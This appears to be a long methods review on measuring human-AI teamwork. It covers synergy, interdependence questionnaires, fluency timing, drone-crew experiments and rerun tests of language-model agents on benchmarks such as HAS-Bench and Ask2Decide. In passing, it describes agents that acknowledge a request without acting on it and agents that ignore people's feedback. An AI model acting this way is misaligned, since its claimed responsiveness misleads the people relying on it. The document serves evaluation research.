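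The argument depends on what A stands for. If A is whether the AI can solve a question by itself, it is always "no" for these questions. A constant carries no information, alone or in combination, so the formal synergy would also be zero. If A is whether the person had access to the AI, it varies, but the gain of 0.80 means A alone predicts success, and step 2 fails. A could also be what the AI wrote in the conversation. An AI that picks the wrong answer may still supply the right formula, and its solo score doesn't limit how much that helps.

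Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the abilities in the study aren't quantities of information and that they are mapping one framework onto another. They also mention that Riedl and Weidmann calculated a formal decomposition and found positive synergy, which is more direct evidence. The best reading of the gain on these questions is that people got something from the conversation beyond a finished answer.

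Even that reading assumes that the AI couldn't solve the questions alone. Chang and colleagues show how much a model's solo score depends on the test format. Many benchmarks make a model reply with a single letter, which leaves it no room to work through a problem. Accuracy measured this way differed from the accuracy of people using the AI by an average of 21 points. When the models could answer freely, the difference fell to 10. If a model failed a question only because it had to reply with a letter, then gave a person the full solution in a chat, the result would look like a joint achievement. Before classing a question as unsolvable for the agent, an evaluator should let the agent answer it several times in the same format it will use with people.

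If a question from the AI reminds someone of a fact they already knew, Riedl and Rosas count the result as synergy, because the fact didn't appear in the person's solo answers. This fits the definition, but a fixed prompt such as "check your units" could have the same effect, so synergy of this kind doesn't require an agent that pays any attention to the person. A control group that received fixed prompts instead of the chatbot would show how much of the gain such prompts can produce.

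### Does only the person adapt?

Riedl and Rosas conclude that in these pairs only the human adapts. They reason that if the AI adapted too, some pairs would do unexpectedly well on some questions and unexpectedly badly on others, so the results would scatter more widely around the model's predictions. The results scattered less than expected (0.658, where 1 is the expected amount). Letting the benefit of collaboration vary with both the person and the difficulty of the question also didn't improve the predictions. The study had an 80% chance of detecting such a variation if it was at least 16% as large as the main effect.

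This is evidence that people bring a steady collaborative skill to every question, but it is weaker evidence that the AI didn't adapt. An AI that adjusted equally well to everyone would raise all the scores without adding scatter, and one that gave extra help to people who were struggling might reduce it.

The claim also seems to conflict with Riedl and Weidmann's finding that moment-to-moment changes in a person's perspective-taking affected the quality of the AI's replies. If the replies changed because the person wrote differently, the AI was responsive in the sense that matters here. Perhaps Riedl and Rosas mean that the AI didn't learn about the particular person and change its approach over time. A chatbot can respond to every message without doing that, so an evaluator should test separately for responsiveness and for adaptation to the person.

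Riedl and Rosas caution that, with a single AI partner, the study can't identify the effect of a particular pairing of person and AI. An example with two hypothetical people and two AI models shows why.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's score | 80 | 60 |
| Ben's score | 60 | 80 |

Ana and Ben both average 70, and so do the two models. All the variation comes from who works with whom. But if both people had used only Model 1, Ana would have looked like the better collaborator in general. To separate the effects of the person, the model and the pairing, each person has to work with several models and each model with several people, preferably with each pairing repeated.

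Even this design wouldn't show which party had adapted. Ana might do well with Model 1 because it adjusts to her, because she has learned its habits, or because its fixed style happens to suit her. Rerunning one of her conversations with one of her messages changed would show whether the model responds to her. Switching off its memory, as Li and Nakahara did, would show whether it has learned about her over time.

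## Use team questionnaires and communication records

Researchers who study human teams rely on questionnaires and on records of who told whom what, and when, because they cannot put a person back into the same moment and change one message. An evaluator can use both for a team with an AI member, although an agent's own questionnaire answers don't mean the same thing as a person's.

### Four ways for work to flow

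The sociologist James Thompson distinguished pooled, sequential and reciprocal interdependence in *Organizations in Action* (1967). Andrew Van de Ven, André Delbecq and Richard Koenig added team interdependence as a fourth type in 1976.

| Form | How work flows | Kitchen example | Usual way to coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Each member adds a separate part to the total | Each cook makes whole soups alone | Common rules |
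| Sequential | Work passes from one member to the next | One cook supplies onions, the other cooks and serves | A plan or schedule |
| Reciprocal | Work passes back and forth | One cook fills the pot, the other brings a dish, the first serves | Adjusting to each other |
| Team | Members work on the same problem at the same time | Both cooks keep changing jobs to deal with a blocked passage | Discussion |

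These forms describe how a task is set up, but a team may work differently. For example, if an agent cooks alone in a kitchen task set up for reciprocal work, the team's work becomes pooled. An evaluator can list the forms the task allows, then label each stretch of a recording with the form the partners used. Stretches of pooled work in a task that rewards reciprocal work are good places to look for bypassing.

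In sequential work, whoever goes first has little need to respond to the others, so a test of responsiveness should include reciprocal or team work, where a fixed routine soon fails.

### What the questionnaires ask

Questionnaires usually distinguish three kinds of interdependence. Task interdependence is how much team members need one another's information, materials or help. Goal interdependence is how much their goals follow from the team's. Outcome interdependence is how much their feedback and rewards depend on the team's results.

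*Relations Between Work Group Characteristics and Effectiveness* (Campion, Medsker and Higgs, 1993) reports data from 391 employees and 70 managers on task interdependence, goal interdependence, and interdependent feedback and rewards. The task items cover whether a member could do their job without information or materials from teammates, and whether teammates need these from them. The goal items cover whether the team's goals determine what a member does each day. The feedback and reward items cover whether a member's evaluation depends on how the whole team performs.

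The two task items measure dependence in opposite directions, so it makes sense to report them separately when one team member is an AI. A person might say that the agent needs onions from them but that they need nothing from the agent, and averaging the two answers would hide this difference.

In *Complex Interdependence in Task-Performing Groups*, Saavedra, Earley and Van Dyne (1993) ran an experiment comparing groups whose tasks involved pooled, sequential, reciprocal or team interdependence. They proposed that performance depends on how the task combines with the group's goals and feedback. Ruth Wageman's *Interdependence and Group Effectiveness* (1995), a study of service technicians, found that groups did worst when their work mixed individual and group elements. A test with an agent can accidentally create such a mixture, for example if the person earns a bonus for their own deliveries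 while the agent was trained with a reward for the team's deliveries.

Wageman's questionnaire has seven items about a group's norms for cooperation and effort. Universität Duisburg-Essen's collection of instruments lists reliabilities of 0.74 for cooperation and 0.63 for effort. Reliability is how consistently the items in a scale measure the same thing, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The scale measures what members expect of one another, not how much their tasks require them to cooperate.

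*Structural interdependence in teams* (Courtright, Thurgood and colleagues, 2015), the largest synthesis of this research, combined 107 samples totaling 7,563 teams. In its model, task interdependence affects performance mainly through how teams plan and carry out their work and how confident they are in their joint ability, while outcome interdependence affects it mainly through cohesion and how members treat one another.

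A shared task reward is a form of outcome interdependence. If sharing outcomes helps human teams mostly by improving relationships, it may do less for an agent that has no relationship to improve. The agent can still learn to cooperate from the reward, but through a different mechanism.

### Which scales suit a team with an AI member

A person can answer most of these questions about an AI teammate. For the agent's side, the evaluator has to find other evidence.

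| What the scale measures | What the person's answer shows | Evidence for the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| Need for a teammate's information or help | How dependent the person feels | The agent's solo score, and whether it uses what the person provides |
| Goal interdependence | Whether the person works towards the team's goal | The agent's instructions or training objective |
| Outcome interdependence | How far the person's feedback or pay depends on the team | The reward function, if there was one |
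| Norms of cooperation | What the person expects of the agent | How the agent responds to requests and difficulties |
| Cohesion | How attached the person feels to the team | No direct equivalent |

A language model will rate its agreement with "I depend on my teammate for information", but its answer may reflect how people usually talk about teamwork or how the prompt describes its role. An evaluator can check for this by giving the same questionnaire to copies of the agent that worked with a helpful person, an idle one, and one whose messages never arrived. If the ratings are the same for all three, they contain no information about dependence. If they differ, they show that the agent can describe the record of its own session, but not that the person's input changed its actions.

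Researchers often average members' answers into a team score after checking that the members agree. With one person and one agent, there is only one usable answer and no agreement to check, so the result describes the person's view of the team.

Scales written for human teams may also contain items that make no sense for a machine, such as whether teammates enjoy spending time together. Neubauer, Lakhmani and colleagues therefore developed a cohesion scale for teams of people and autonomous systems. They wrote new items, checked their content and used an online study to narrow the list.

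### Measuring fluency

Robotics researchers use "fluency" to mean how smoothly partners coordinate their actions. The roboticist Guy Hoffman proposed four measures of it, each as a share of total task time: human idle time, robot idle time, concurrent activity (when both are active) and functional delay. Functional delay is the time between one partner finishing an action and the other starting the next. It's negative if the second partner starts before the first finishes.

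Suppose a person and a robot take turns in a 100-second task. The person works from 0 to 20 seconds and from 46 to 70, and the robot works from 24 to 50 and from 80 to 100.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human idle time | 100 − 20 − 24 | 56% |
| Robot idle time | 100 − 26 − 20 | 54% |
| Concurrent activity | 46 to 50 | 4% |
| Concurrent idleness | 20 to 24, and 70 to 80 | 14% |
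| Functional delay | 4 − 4 + 10 | 10% |

None of these figures shows whether the robot responds to the person. A robot on a timer would have no functional delay if the timer matched the person's pace. To find out, the evaluator can ask the person to work more slowly in some rounds. A responsive robot will wait for the person, so the delay will stay about the same, while a robot on a timer will start too early.

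Fluency questionnaires ask people to rate statements, for example that the team worked fluently together, that the robot was trustworthy or that it contributed to the team's success. In *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (2023), Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues tested whether such ratings follow the timing measures. They filmed a person and a robot arm working at a table and made five sets of three videos with different timing. About 50 people watched each set and rated eight statements after every video.

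For 33 of the 40 combinations of video set and statement, the ratings supported the conclusion that timing made no difference. The clearest exception was the statement that the team worked fluently together. Agreement rose when the person and the robot were active at the same time for 49% of the task instead of 28%. The Bayes factor was 18, meaning the ratings were 18 times as probable if the video mattered as if it didn't. There was very weak evidence (a Bayes factor of 1.5) that more functional delay made the robot seem less cooperative.

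The viewers only watched videos, and someone who has to wait for a robot may care more about delays. Some of the differences were also small, such as human idle time of 73% in one video and 86% in another. Even so, Weiss and colleagues' results are a reason not to use one kind of measure in place of the other.

### A synthetic pilot in a drone crew

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes experiments that combined several of these methods. The three-member crew of a simulated drone has to photograph targets. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target, the pilot and photographer negotiate speed and altitude, and the photographer tells the others whether the picture was good. The work is partly sequential and partly reciprocal, and the crew members communicate only by typed messages.

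In the main experiment, 30 crews each flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. The pilot was a computer program in ten "synthetic" crews, an inexperienced person in ten control crews, and a researcher in ten "experimenter" crews. The researcher followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time. The navigators and photographers were always ordinary participants.

The program used ACT-R, a framework for modelling human thought, and had 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It couldn't handle all the ways people write, so its teammates received a template for their messages. Current language models don't need a template, and we can infer little about them from the program's weaknesses, but the experiment's design is still useful.

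| Measure | Synthetic | Control | Experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
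| Questions about others' status, last mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, conclude that synthetic crews performed as well as control crews over whole missions. The difference in team score wasn't statistically significant, but the experiment had only ten crews of each type. The true difference would have to be at least about 125 points to give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting it, so either type of crew could still be considerably better than the other.

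The AI pilot's score depended heavily on its partners. It averaged 889 points in 120 earlier test runs with simple software partners, more than the human pilots in the control crews, but only 608 with people. An evaluator who had tested it only with software would have expected it to outperform a novice.

In four missions, a technical fault stopped the program from interacting with its teammates, even when they wrote to it correctly and on time. Cooke and colleagues treated the scores as missing and filled them in with statistical estimates. This makes sense for judging how the program performs when it works. Someone evaluating responsiveness should also report how often people got no response, because the estimated scores don't reflect those failures.

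### Does the agent cause the difference, or people's beliefs about it?

Synthetic crews photographed targets less efficiently than control crews. The program may have been a poor teammate, but an earlier experiment in the same project suggests that the crews' belief that their pilot was synthetic could also explain the difference. All 20 crews in that experiment had human pilots, whom the other two members couldn't see. Cooke and colleagues told half of the crews that the pilot was synthetic and the other half that the pilot was a person working elsewhere.

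The average team scores were nearly identical, at 256 for the crews that expected a synthetic pilot and 259 for the others. But Demir, McNeese and Cooke analysed the experiment further in *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors* and found that the crews expecting a human pilot handled targets more efficiently. Some of the gap in the main experiment may therefore come from how people treat a teammate they believe is a machine.

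Crews that expected a synthetic pilot also made more suggestions than the other crews (696 against 511), which Cooke and colleagues interpret as a greater wish for control. The evidence is weak, because the average difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant. Most of the people who had expected a synthetic pilot also said afterwards that they had suspected a human one, though being asked about it may have given them the idea.

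An evaluator could separate the effect of the agent from that of the label by using four conditions, in which people work with either a real agent or a hidden person and are told that it is either an agent or a human. If a person described as an agent has the same effect as the real agent, the agent's behaviour isn't the cause.

### Information pushed and pulled

Team researchers call volunteering information "pushing" and asking for it "pulling". Experienced teams often push more and pull less as members learn what the others need. Questions about others' status fell by almost half between the first and last missions in the control crews, but didn't fall in the synthetic crews. Cooke and colleagues take this as a sign that coordination in the synthetic crews failed to mature.

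They also describe synthetic crews as pulling more information than they pushed, but the published counts don't show this. Synthetic crews volunteered fewer status updates than the other crews, but they also asked far fewer questions. They repeated requests more often, but still less than once on average. On these figures, they exchanged less information overall.

Pulling can show that an agent depends on a person, if the agent asks for a fact only that person has and then acts on the answer. An agent that never asks may be anticipating the answer or ignoring the person. Message totals for the whole team can't distinguish these cases, and an agent can raise them by announcing its altitude every minute, even if nobody needs it. An evaluator should therefore record who sent each message, who received it, whether the receiver already had the information, and what the receiver did next.

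The timing of messages provides another measure. For each target, let I be the time when the navigator gives the information, N the time when the pilot and photographer negotiate, and F the time when the photographer reports a good picture. The coordination score is

κ = (F − I) / (F − N)

If these happen at minutes 2, 5 and 8, the score is 6/3 = 2. A score above 1 means the information came before the negotiation, as it should, and below 1 means it came afterwards.

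The score also depends on whether teammates type or speak. In an experiment with 20 all-human crews, Cooke and colleagues found lower coordination scores with typed messages than with speech, although team performance didn't differ significantly. People read a typed message an average of 10.5 seconds after their teammate sent it. An agent can read messages immediately, so evaluators should measure delays in each direction separately and compare only teams that use the same channel.

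### Rigid, unstable and in between

The researchers also studied how regular the crews' communication was. One of their measures, determinism, starts with a record of which members sent a message in each minute. The analyst compares every minute with every other. Two minutes match if each member did the same thing in both, either sending a message or staying silent. Determinism is the share of these matches that belong to longer matching sequences:

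determinism = matches in sequences / all matches

Determinism is 100% if the navigator, pilot and photographer always write in the same order, one per minute, and lower if they write at random.

*Team coordination and effectiveness in human autonomy teaming* (2019) reports that the synthetic crews were rigid, the control crews were unstable, and the experimenter crews were in between, a state it calls metastable. The experimenter crews performed best, and the study concludes that performance is highest with moderate stability and some flexibility.

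The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the crews with moderately stable communication were also the only ones with an expert pilot, who would have raised their scores anyway. To isolate the effect of stability, researchers would need to compare crews with equally skilled pilots, or vary how strictly the same pilot follows a script.

A crew that has stopped communicating can also have high determinism, because long periods of silence match each other minute after minute. An agent that has learned a person's habits and adapts to them may also produce a regular pattern because it's responsive. Evaluators can use stability to decide where to look more closely, but it doesn't show who depends on whom.

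### Why teammates are not independent data points

After the experiment on beliefs, the navigator and photographer in each crew rated the pilot. Those who thought the pilot was synthetic agreed more strongly that the pilot was a good team member (p = 0.003). The analysis treated the 40 ratings as independent, but they came from 20 crews, and two people who worked with the same pilot are likely to have similar opinions.

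If the correlation between two teammates' ratings is ρ, then n ratings are only as informative about the average as

n / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 40 ratings are worth about 27. With a correlation of 1, they are worth 20, because the second rating from each crew adds nothing. The latter always applies to a shared score, so an evaluator who enters it once for the person and once for the agent has doubled the sample on paper only.

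In this case, the result is still significant at the 0.05 level after the correction. Dividing the reported F of 10.53 by 1 + ρ and counting crews instead of people gives a p-value of about 0.02 if ρ is 0.5 and about 0.03 if it's 1. A weaker result might not have stayed significant. In comparisons within a crew, ignoring the similarity between teammates' ratings can instead hide a real difference between the navigator's view and the photographer's.

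The actor-partner interdependence model, which the psychologist David Kenny and others developed for couples and other pairs, uses the connection between partners instead of treating it as a nuisance. Suppose X is how many onions each partner hands over in the first half of a game and Y is how many they hand over in the second half. The model has one equation for the agent (A) and one for the person (H):

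Y_A = c_A + a_A X_A + p_A X_H + e_A

Y_H = c_H + a_H X_H + p_H X_A + e_H

Each c is a constant. Each actor effect a measures how a party's earlier behaviour predicts its own later behaviour, and each partner effect p measures how a party's earlier behaviour predicts the other party's later behaviour. The error terms e may be correlated, because both partners work in the same kitchen and a difficult layout affects both.

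Imagine that the estimates are these:

| | Actor effect | Partner effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.7 | 0 |
| Person | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Only the person seems to adapt to their partner. If the agent hands over four more onions in the first half, the model predicts that the person will hand over two more in the second half. It predicts no change in the agent when the person hands over four more.

Actor and partner effects resemble actor and partner control in interdependence theory, but the analyst estimates them from the behaviour of many pairs instead of calculating them from payoffs. Like other patterns in recorded play, they don't prove influence. For example, people who start generously may differ from others in ways that affect the agent later. Asking a randomly chosen group of people to hand over more in the first half would make the agent's partner effect much easier to interpret.

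The reverse effect is also hard to estimate with only one agent, because differences in its early behaviour come partly from how each person treated it. An evaluator can get independent variation by using several agents or by varying one agent's early behaviour at random. The model also requires comparable data from both sides, which rules out comparing a person's satisfaction to an agent's self-report. An evaluator can still use the agent's actions to predict the person's satisfaction, but this covers only half of the model.

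### When impressions and behaviour disagree

In the experiment on beliefs, people thought more highly of their pilot when it was labeled a machine. They also reported a lower workload by the last mission, although all the pilots were human and the team scores were the same. People may expect less of a machine and be impressed when it does well.

*Who/What is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) compared all-human teams with mixed teams of people and AI in a simulated emergency. The all-human teams reported the strongest sense of shared understanding but performed worse than the mixed teams, and this sense of understanding didn't predict performance.

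People's ratings can therefore be too high or too low, so an evaluator can't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount. Impressions seem most likely to match the record when the behaviour is easy to see, such as both partners standing idle. Responsiveness is harder to judge because a person sees only what the agent did. That may be why Biswas and colleagues' participants rated their agents as more responsive than the counts of unused offers suggested.

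Evaluators can narrow the gap by also asking questions more specific than whether the agent was a good teammate. For example, an evaluator can stop the game after a person sets out an onion and ask what the agent will do next and what it would have done without the onion. The evaluator can then check the first answer against the recording and the second against a rerun with the onion removed.

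## Assess language-model agents that work with people

A cooking agent works in a kitchen with few objects and has only six possible actions, so an evaluator can take an onion off the counter and rerun the agent. At any step, a language-model agent that writes a report with someone or repairs their software can search for information, edit a file, run a program or write a message in any words, so its possible actions can't all be listed. Evaluators therefore can't apply the influence formula for actions directly and have to compare features of the work instead.

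The tasks also last longer, so a remark early in a session may affect an edit an hour later, or it may have no effect. A language model can acknowledge a request without acting on it. For example, it can promise to convert prices to euros and then deliver the table in dollars. The evaluator therefore has to look for the response in the plan, the files and the result, not in the acknowledgement.

### Change one message and run the agent again

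To find out whether a message mattered, the evaluator changes it and sees whether the agent's work changes too:

1. Pick a message with a fact that the agent needs and can't find elsewhere, for example that one driver has to be back by 10:00. Write down what the agent should do differently because of it.
2. Save everything the agent had just before the message arrived, including the conversation, the files, its notes and the state of its tools.
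3. Prepare several versions. Keep the message as it was, delete it, change the fact (11:30 instead of 10:00), and deliver it late, after the agent has made a plan.
4. Add a control version with an irrelevant message of the same length.
5. Run every version several times with the same settings.
6. Compare the plans, the edits and the results, without telling the judges which version they are looking at.

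Changing the fact usually gives the clearest result, because the conversation stays almost the same. Deleting the message may lead the agent to ask for the missing fact, which is also worth recording. The late version tests whether the agent will revise work it has already done, which it may fail to do even if it follows the early message.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) recommends this kind of rerun over the common practice of reading a finished transcript and naming the cause. It also describes a variation that attributes the same words to a different source. It cites an experiment in which models openly corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claim seemed to come from someone else than when it appeared in their own reasoning. An evaluator could put the driver's deadline in a file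 instead of a message. If the agent acts on the deadline either way, it depends on the information but not on getting it from a person.

The saved files have to date from before the message that gives the deadline. If the agent has already changed a route because of the deadline, deleting the message from the conversation doesn't undo that change. Replaying the user's later messages can also reveal the deadline if one of them repeats it. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replays recorded user messages this way after changing one of an assistant's replies. It is safer to stop each run before the person's next message or to let a simulated partner answer.

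An evaluator who tests each message in turn, as *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does with the documents a search agent finds, can also miss the effect of a repeated fact. If two messages contain the same fact, deleting only one may change nothing, so the evaluator may have to delete both to see an effect.

### Separate the effect from ordinary variation

Two runs of the same agent from the same point can differ a great deal. Suppose the evaluator measures the share of lines that differ between two finished documents. Pairs of runs with the original message differ in 40% of their lines, pairs with the altered message in 44%, and mixed pairs in 46%. The effect of the message is the extra difference in the mixed pairs:

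d(original, altered) − [ d(original, original) + d(altered, altered) ] / 2 = 46 − 42 = 4 points

An evaluator who ran each version once would have seen a difference of about 46% and might have concluded that the message changed almost half the document.

Three runs of each version are too few for this comparison. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those splits put all the higher results in one group, so chance alone would separate the versions completely one time in ten. With five runs of each, there are 252 splits and the chance falls below 1%. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests whether replacing an agent's action repairs a failed run, using five runs with the replacement and five comparison runs. The comparison runs replay the agent's original action from the same restored point, which shows how often the agent would have recovered without the replacement.

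Answering a narrow question takes less data than comparing whole documents. If the plan has the driver back by 10:00 in nine of ten runs with the original message and in two of ten with the altered one, changing the message lowered the rate of that choice by 70 percentage points, however much the rest of the plan varied.

The evaluator should compare the agent's first plan and first edits across runs, as well as the final result. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the option that a web-browsing agent had chosen and ran the agent again. One step later, the agent made the same choice in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time. By the end of a long task, such differences can hide the effect of a single message.

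Restoring the saved state can fail without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position of the random-number generator, and including it made every copy match the original. The final grade never differed, so checking only the grade would have missed the problem. The experiment used a fixed program in place of a language model. With a commercial model, exact repetition may be impossible, so the evaluator has to check that the unaltered reruns resemble the original session on average.

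### HAS-Bench and its three channels

Rerunning an agent tests one message at a time. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-BENCH*, compare whole tasks with and without a human partner. They adapted 397 tasks from earlier benchmarks: 94 in retail, 100 in telephone support, 31 in air travel, 115 in programming, 30 in research planning and 27 in bargaining. A language model, GPT-4.1, plays the people. It can take part through three channels, and either side can start an exchange:

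- **Clarification** supplies missing information before the agent commits to something.
- **Feedback** evaluates or corrects work that already exists.
- **Control** approves, blocks or takes over an action.

The main comparison is between full automation, where the agent doesn't know there is anyone to ask, and equal partnership, where all three channels are open and the simulated person mostly responds to the agent's requests. The table shows how much each agent gained from the partnership, averaged over the six areas. The task score gives partial credit. The rescue rate is the share of the tasks an agent failed under full automation that it passed in equal partnership.

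| Agent | Success rate | Task score | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +16.9 points | +20.5 points | 28.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +13.7 | +19.2 | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +8.9 | +10.3 | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +2.5 | +7.0 | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.2 | +0.5 | 0.5% |

Success was 8.4 points higher on average with a partner. The rescue rate, which is the share of an agent's solo failures that it passed with a partner, overstates the benefit because it leaves out tasks the agent passed alone and then failed with a partner. DeepSeek-V3 passed 6 of the 30 research tasks alone and 6 with a partner, yet its rescue rate was 25%. With a partner, it passed six of the 24 tasks it had failed alone, so it must have failed all six it had passed alone. On programming tasks, GPT-4.1-mini gained 29 and lost 20. Wu and colleagues ran each task once per condition, so their results can't show how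 many of these changes came from the partner and how many from ordinary variation.

On 35 tasks where some actions need a person's permission, safety rose by 26.9 points on average. A run counts as safe if the agent takes none of those actions without approval. Part of the gain follows from the design, because a fully automated agent cannot get approval, so any protected action it takes counts as unsafe. Under equal partnership, the system sends medium- and high-risk actions to the person. An agent can also be safe by getting little done. With only the control channel open, GPT-4.1 was safe on 100% of these tasks, but its task score was 38.6%, compared with 47.4% when all three channels were open.

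Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 with one channel open at a time. Clarification fixed the most failures when the person had facts the agent lacked (48%) or unstated requirements (29%, compared with 17% for feedback). Feedback worked best when the task needed repeated checking. In five of the six task types, the best single channel did better than all three together, though some of the gaps are small.

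More initiative from the person had mixed effects. In a third condition, the simulated person volunteered prepared information at a fixed moment. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 52.2% to 63.5% in programming and from 66.7% to 70.0% in research. It passed 27 tasks it had failed under equal partnership, but failed 13 it had passed. A language model reviewed the 13 failures and attributed seven to input that came too early and six to redundant or distracting input.

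### What the process measures capture

HAS-Bench also grades how the agent and the person worked together. GPT-4.1 scores every measure below except the human intervention rate, which is a count.

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification quality | Whether each question is relevant, specific, timely and new (0 to 2, rescaled to 0 to 1) | It ignores what the agent did with the answer |
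| Feedback utilisation | Share of the person's comments that the agent acted on within its next five steps | The agent might have made the same change anyway |
| Control request justification | Whether each request for approval was warranted (same scale) | An agent that never asks for approval gets no score |
| Action safety | Whether every action in a run was safe | Doing very little is safe |
| Initiative entropy | How evenly the participants take the initiative | Partners who ignore each other can score highly |
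| Human intervention rate | The human share of all steps | Steps count even if they change nothing |

In HAS-Bench's programming tasks, GPT-4.1's questions scored 0.99 out of 1 for quality, but it acted on only 20% of feedback, which here means comments on existing work. In research tasks, the figures were 0.71 and 54%. An agent can therefore ask good questions and still make little use of a person's feedback. These figures don't show whether GPT-4.1 used the answers to its questions, because HAS-Bench doesn't measure that separately.

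The judge's instructions rightly don't count a polite acknowledgement as feedback utilisation if the agent's behaviour doesn't change. They also mention the agent acting differently from how it would have acted without the feedback, which a judge can't see in a transcript. Rerunning a sample of the interactions without the feedback would show how often the judge is right.

In research planning, Claude Sonnet 4 delivered a proposal in 86.7% of cases, with the simulated person contributing only 10.9% of the steps, and none of the proposals passed. Wu and colleagues conclude that it finished too early without engaging its partner. However, it also passed none of these tasks under full automation, and its task score was nearly the same alone (22.7%) as with a partner (21.3%). It may have bypassed useful help, or it may have been unable to meet the judge's standard even with help. Rerunning the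 test with a simulated person who volunteers the missing requirements would help to separate these explanations.

The same agent's results show that the number of human turns is a poor measure of collaboration. In bargaining, the simulated person contributed 93.7% of the steps, and Claude Sonnet 4 again had a success rate of zero. Its success rate was the same when human involvement was highest as when it was lowest.

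The involvement rates are uncertain. For GPT-4.1 under equal partnership, the main table gives 32.2% in programming and 19.9% in research, but a figure gives 22% and 7%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Another limit is that the size of the effect depends on which model simulates the user. In a check on 60 tasks, GPT-4.1's success rate was 15.0% alone and between 26.7% and 40.0% with a partner, depending on which of four models played the person. All four partners raised the success rate, but the largest gain was more than twice the smallest. Human reviewers approved 91.1% of a sample of 79 scenarios, which supports the tasks but not the judge's ratings. Wu and colleagues describe a plan to have people label 600 items to check those ratings, but they give no agreement figures. The agents are also models from 2024 and 2025, so the results are little evidence of how current models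 work with people.

### When newer models ask for help

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well more recent models ask for information. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or scheduling staff. The agent gets a request and incomplete records. Before it submits a plan, it can question an "operator" who knows facts that the records lack. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it up to twice.

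Mathematical software calculates how much each hidden fact matters. A plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. For a fact h, the cost of not knowing is

regret(h) = minₓ max[ loss of plan x if h is false, loss of plan x if h is true ]

The regret is the loss of the safest plan for an agent that doesn't know whether h holds. If one plan is best either way, the regret is zero and the agent doesn't need to ask. In one task, an agent plans rides for two vehicles. Learning that vehicle 1 has to return by 10:00 instead of 11:40 matters a lot (a regret of 0.353). A similar deadline for vehicle 2 has a regret of zero because the best plan already meets it. Tang and colleagues call similar facts that don't affect the plan "twins". An agent that asks about everything will learn both facts, while one that considers what its plan depends on should learn the first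 more often than the second.

The value of a fact also depends on what the agent already knows. Once the agent knows all the other hidden facts, the regret for vehicle 1's deadline drops to 0.007. An evaluator who judges each question separately could therefore rate a question as useful even though earlier answers had made it almost pointless.

| Agent | Questions per task | First plans nobody could carry out | Useful facts learned | Twins learned |
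|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

The agents were much better at planning than at gathering the facts they needed. GPT-6.1 Sol's average loss was 0.03 when it received all the facts at the start and 0.60 when it had to ask for them. On 17 of the larger tasks, it asked more questions, 11.2 on average, but learned only 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the twins, so it targeted useful facts no better than if it had picked among the facts at random.

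The rules of the test may account for some of this. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so that the agent can't get every fact at once by asking whether there is anything else it should know. But that is a sensible question to ask a colleague, and a real dispatcher would probably answer it. The main results also come from one run per task with a simulated operator.

Tang and colleagues based that operator on 79 sessions in which 19 people played the role. In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. An agent that works with people therefore often has to ask why they rejected its plan.

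An agent's final result is a poor measure of whether it asks questions. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost none, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after rejections, because an agent can learn from a rejection alone that something is wrong. Tang and colleagues therefore score the first plan separately.

### Asking is different from using the answer

Ask2Decide shows whether an agent obtained the facts it needed. An evaluator can find out whether the agent used those facts by changing the operator's answer and rerunning the agent. The table compares four invented agents on ten tasks, each of which requires one fact that only the operator knows.

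| Agent | Questions asked | Tasks where it learned the fact | Tasks where changing the fact changed the plan as it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses without asking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks three vague questions per task | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks the right question and keeps its original plan | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Asks the right question and uses the answer | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Counting questions ranks the second agent first and can't distinguish the last two. Counting human turns has the same problem, because every answer adds a turn. The first agent has a zero in the last column because it never asked for the fact and so never received it. A separate run in which the person volunteers the fact would show whether this agent can use help it doesn't ask for.

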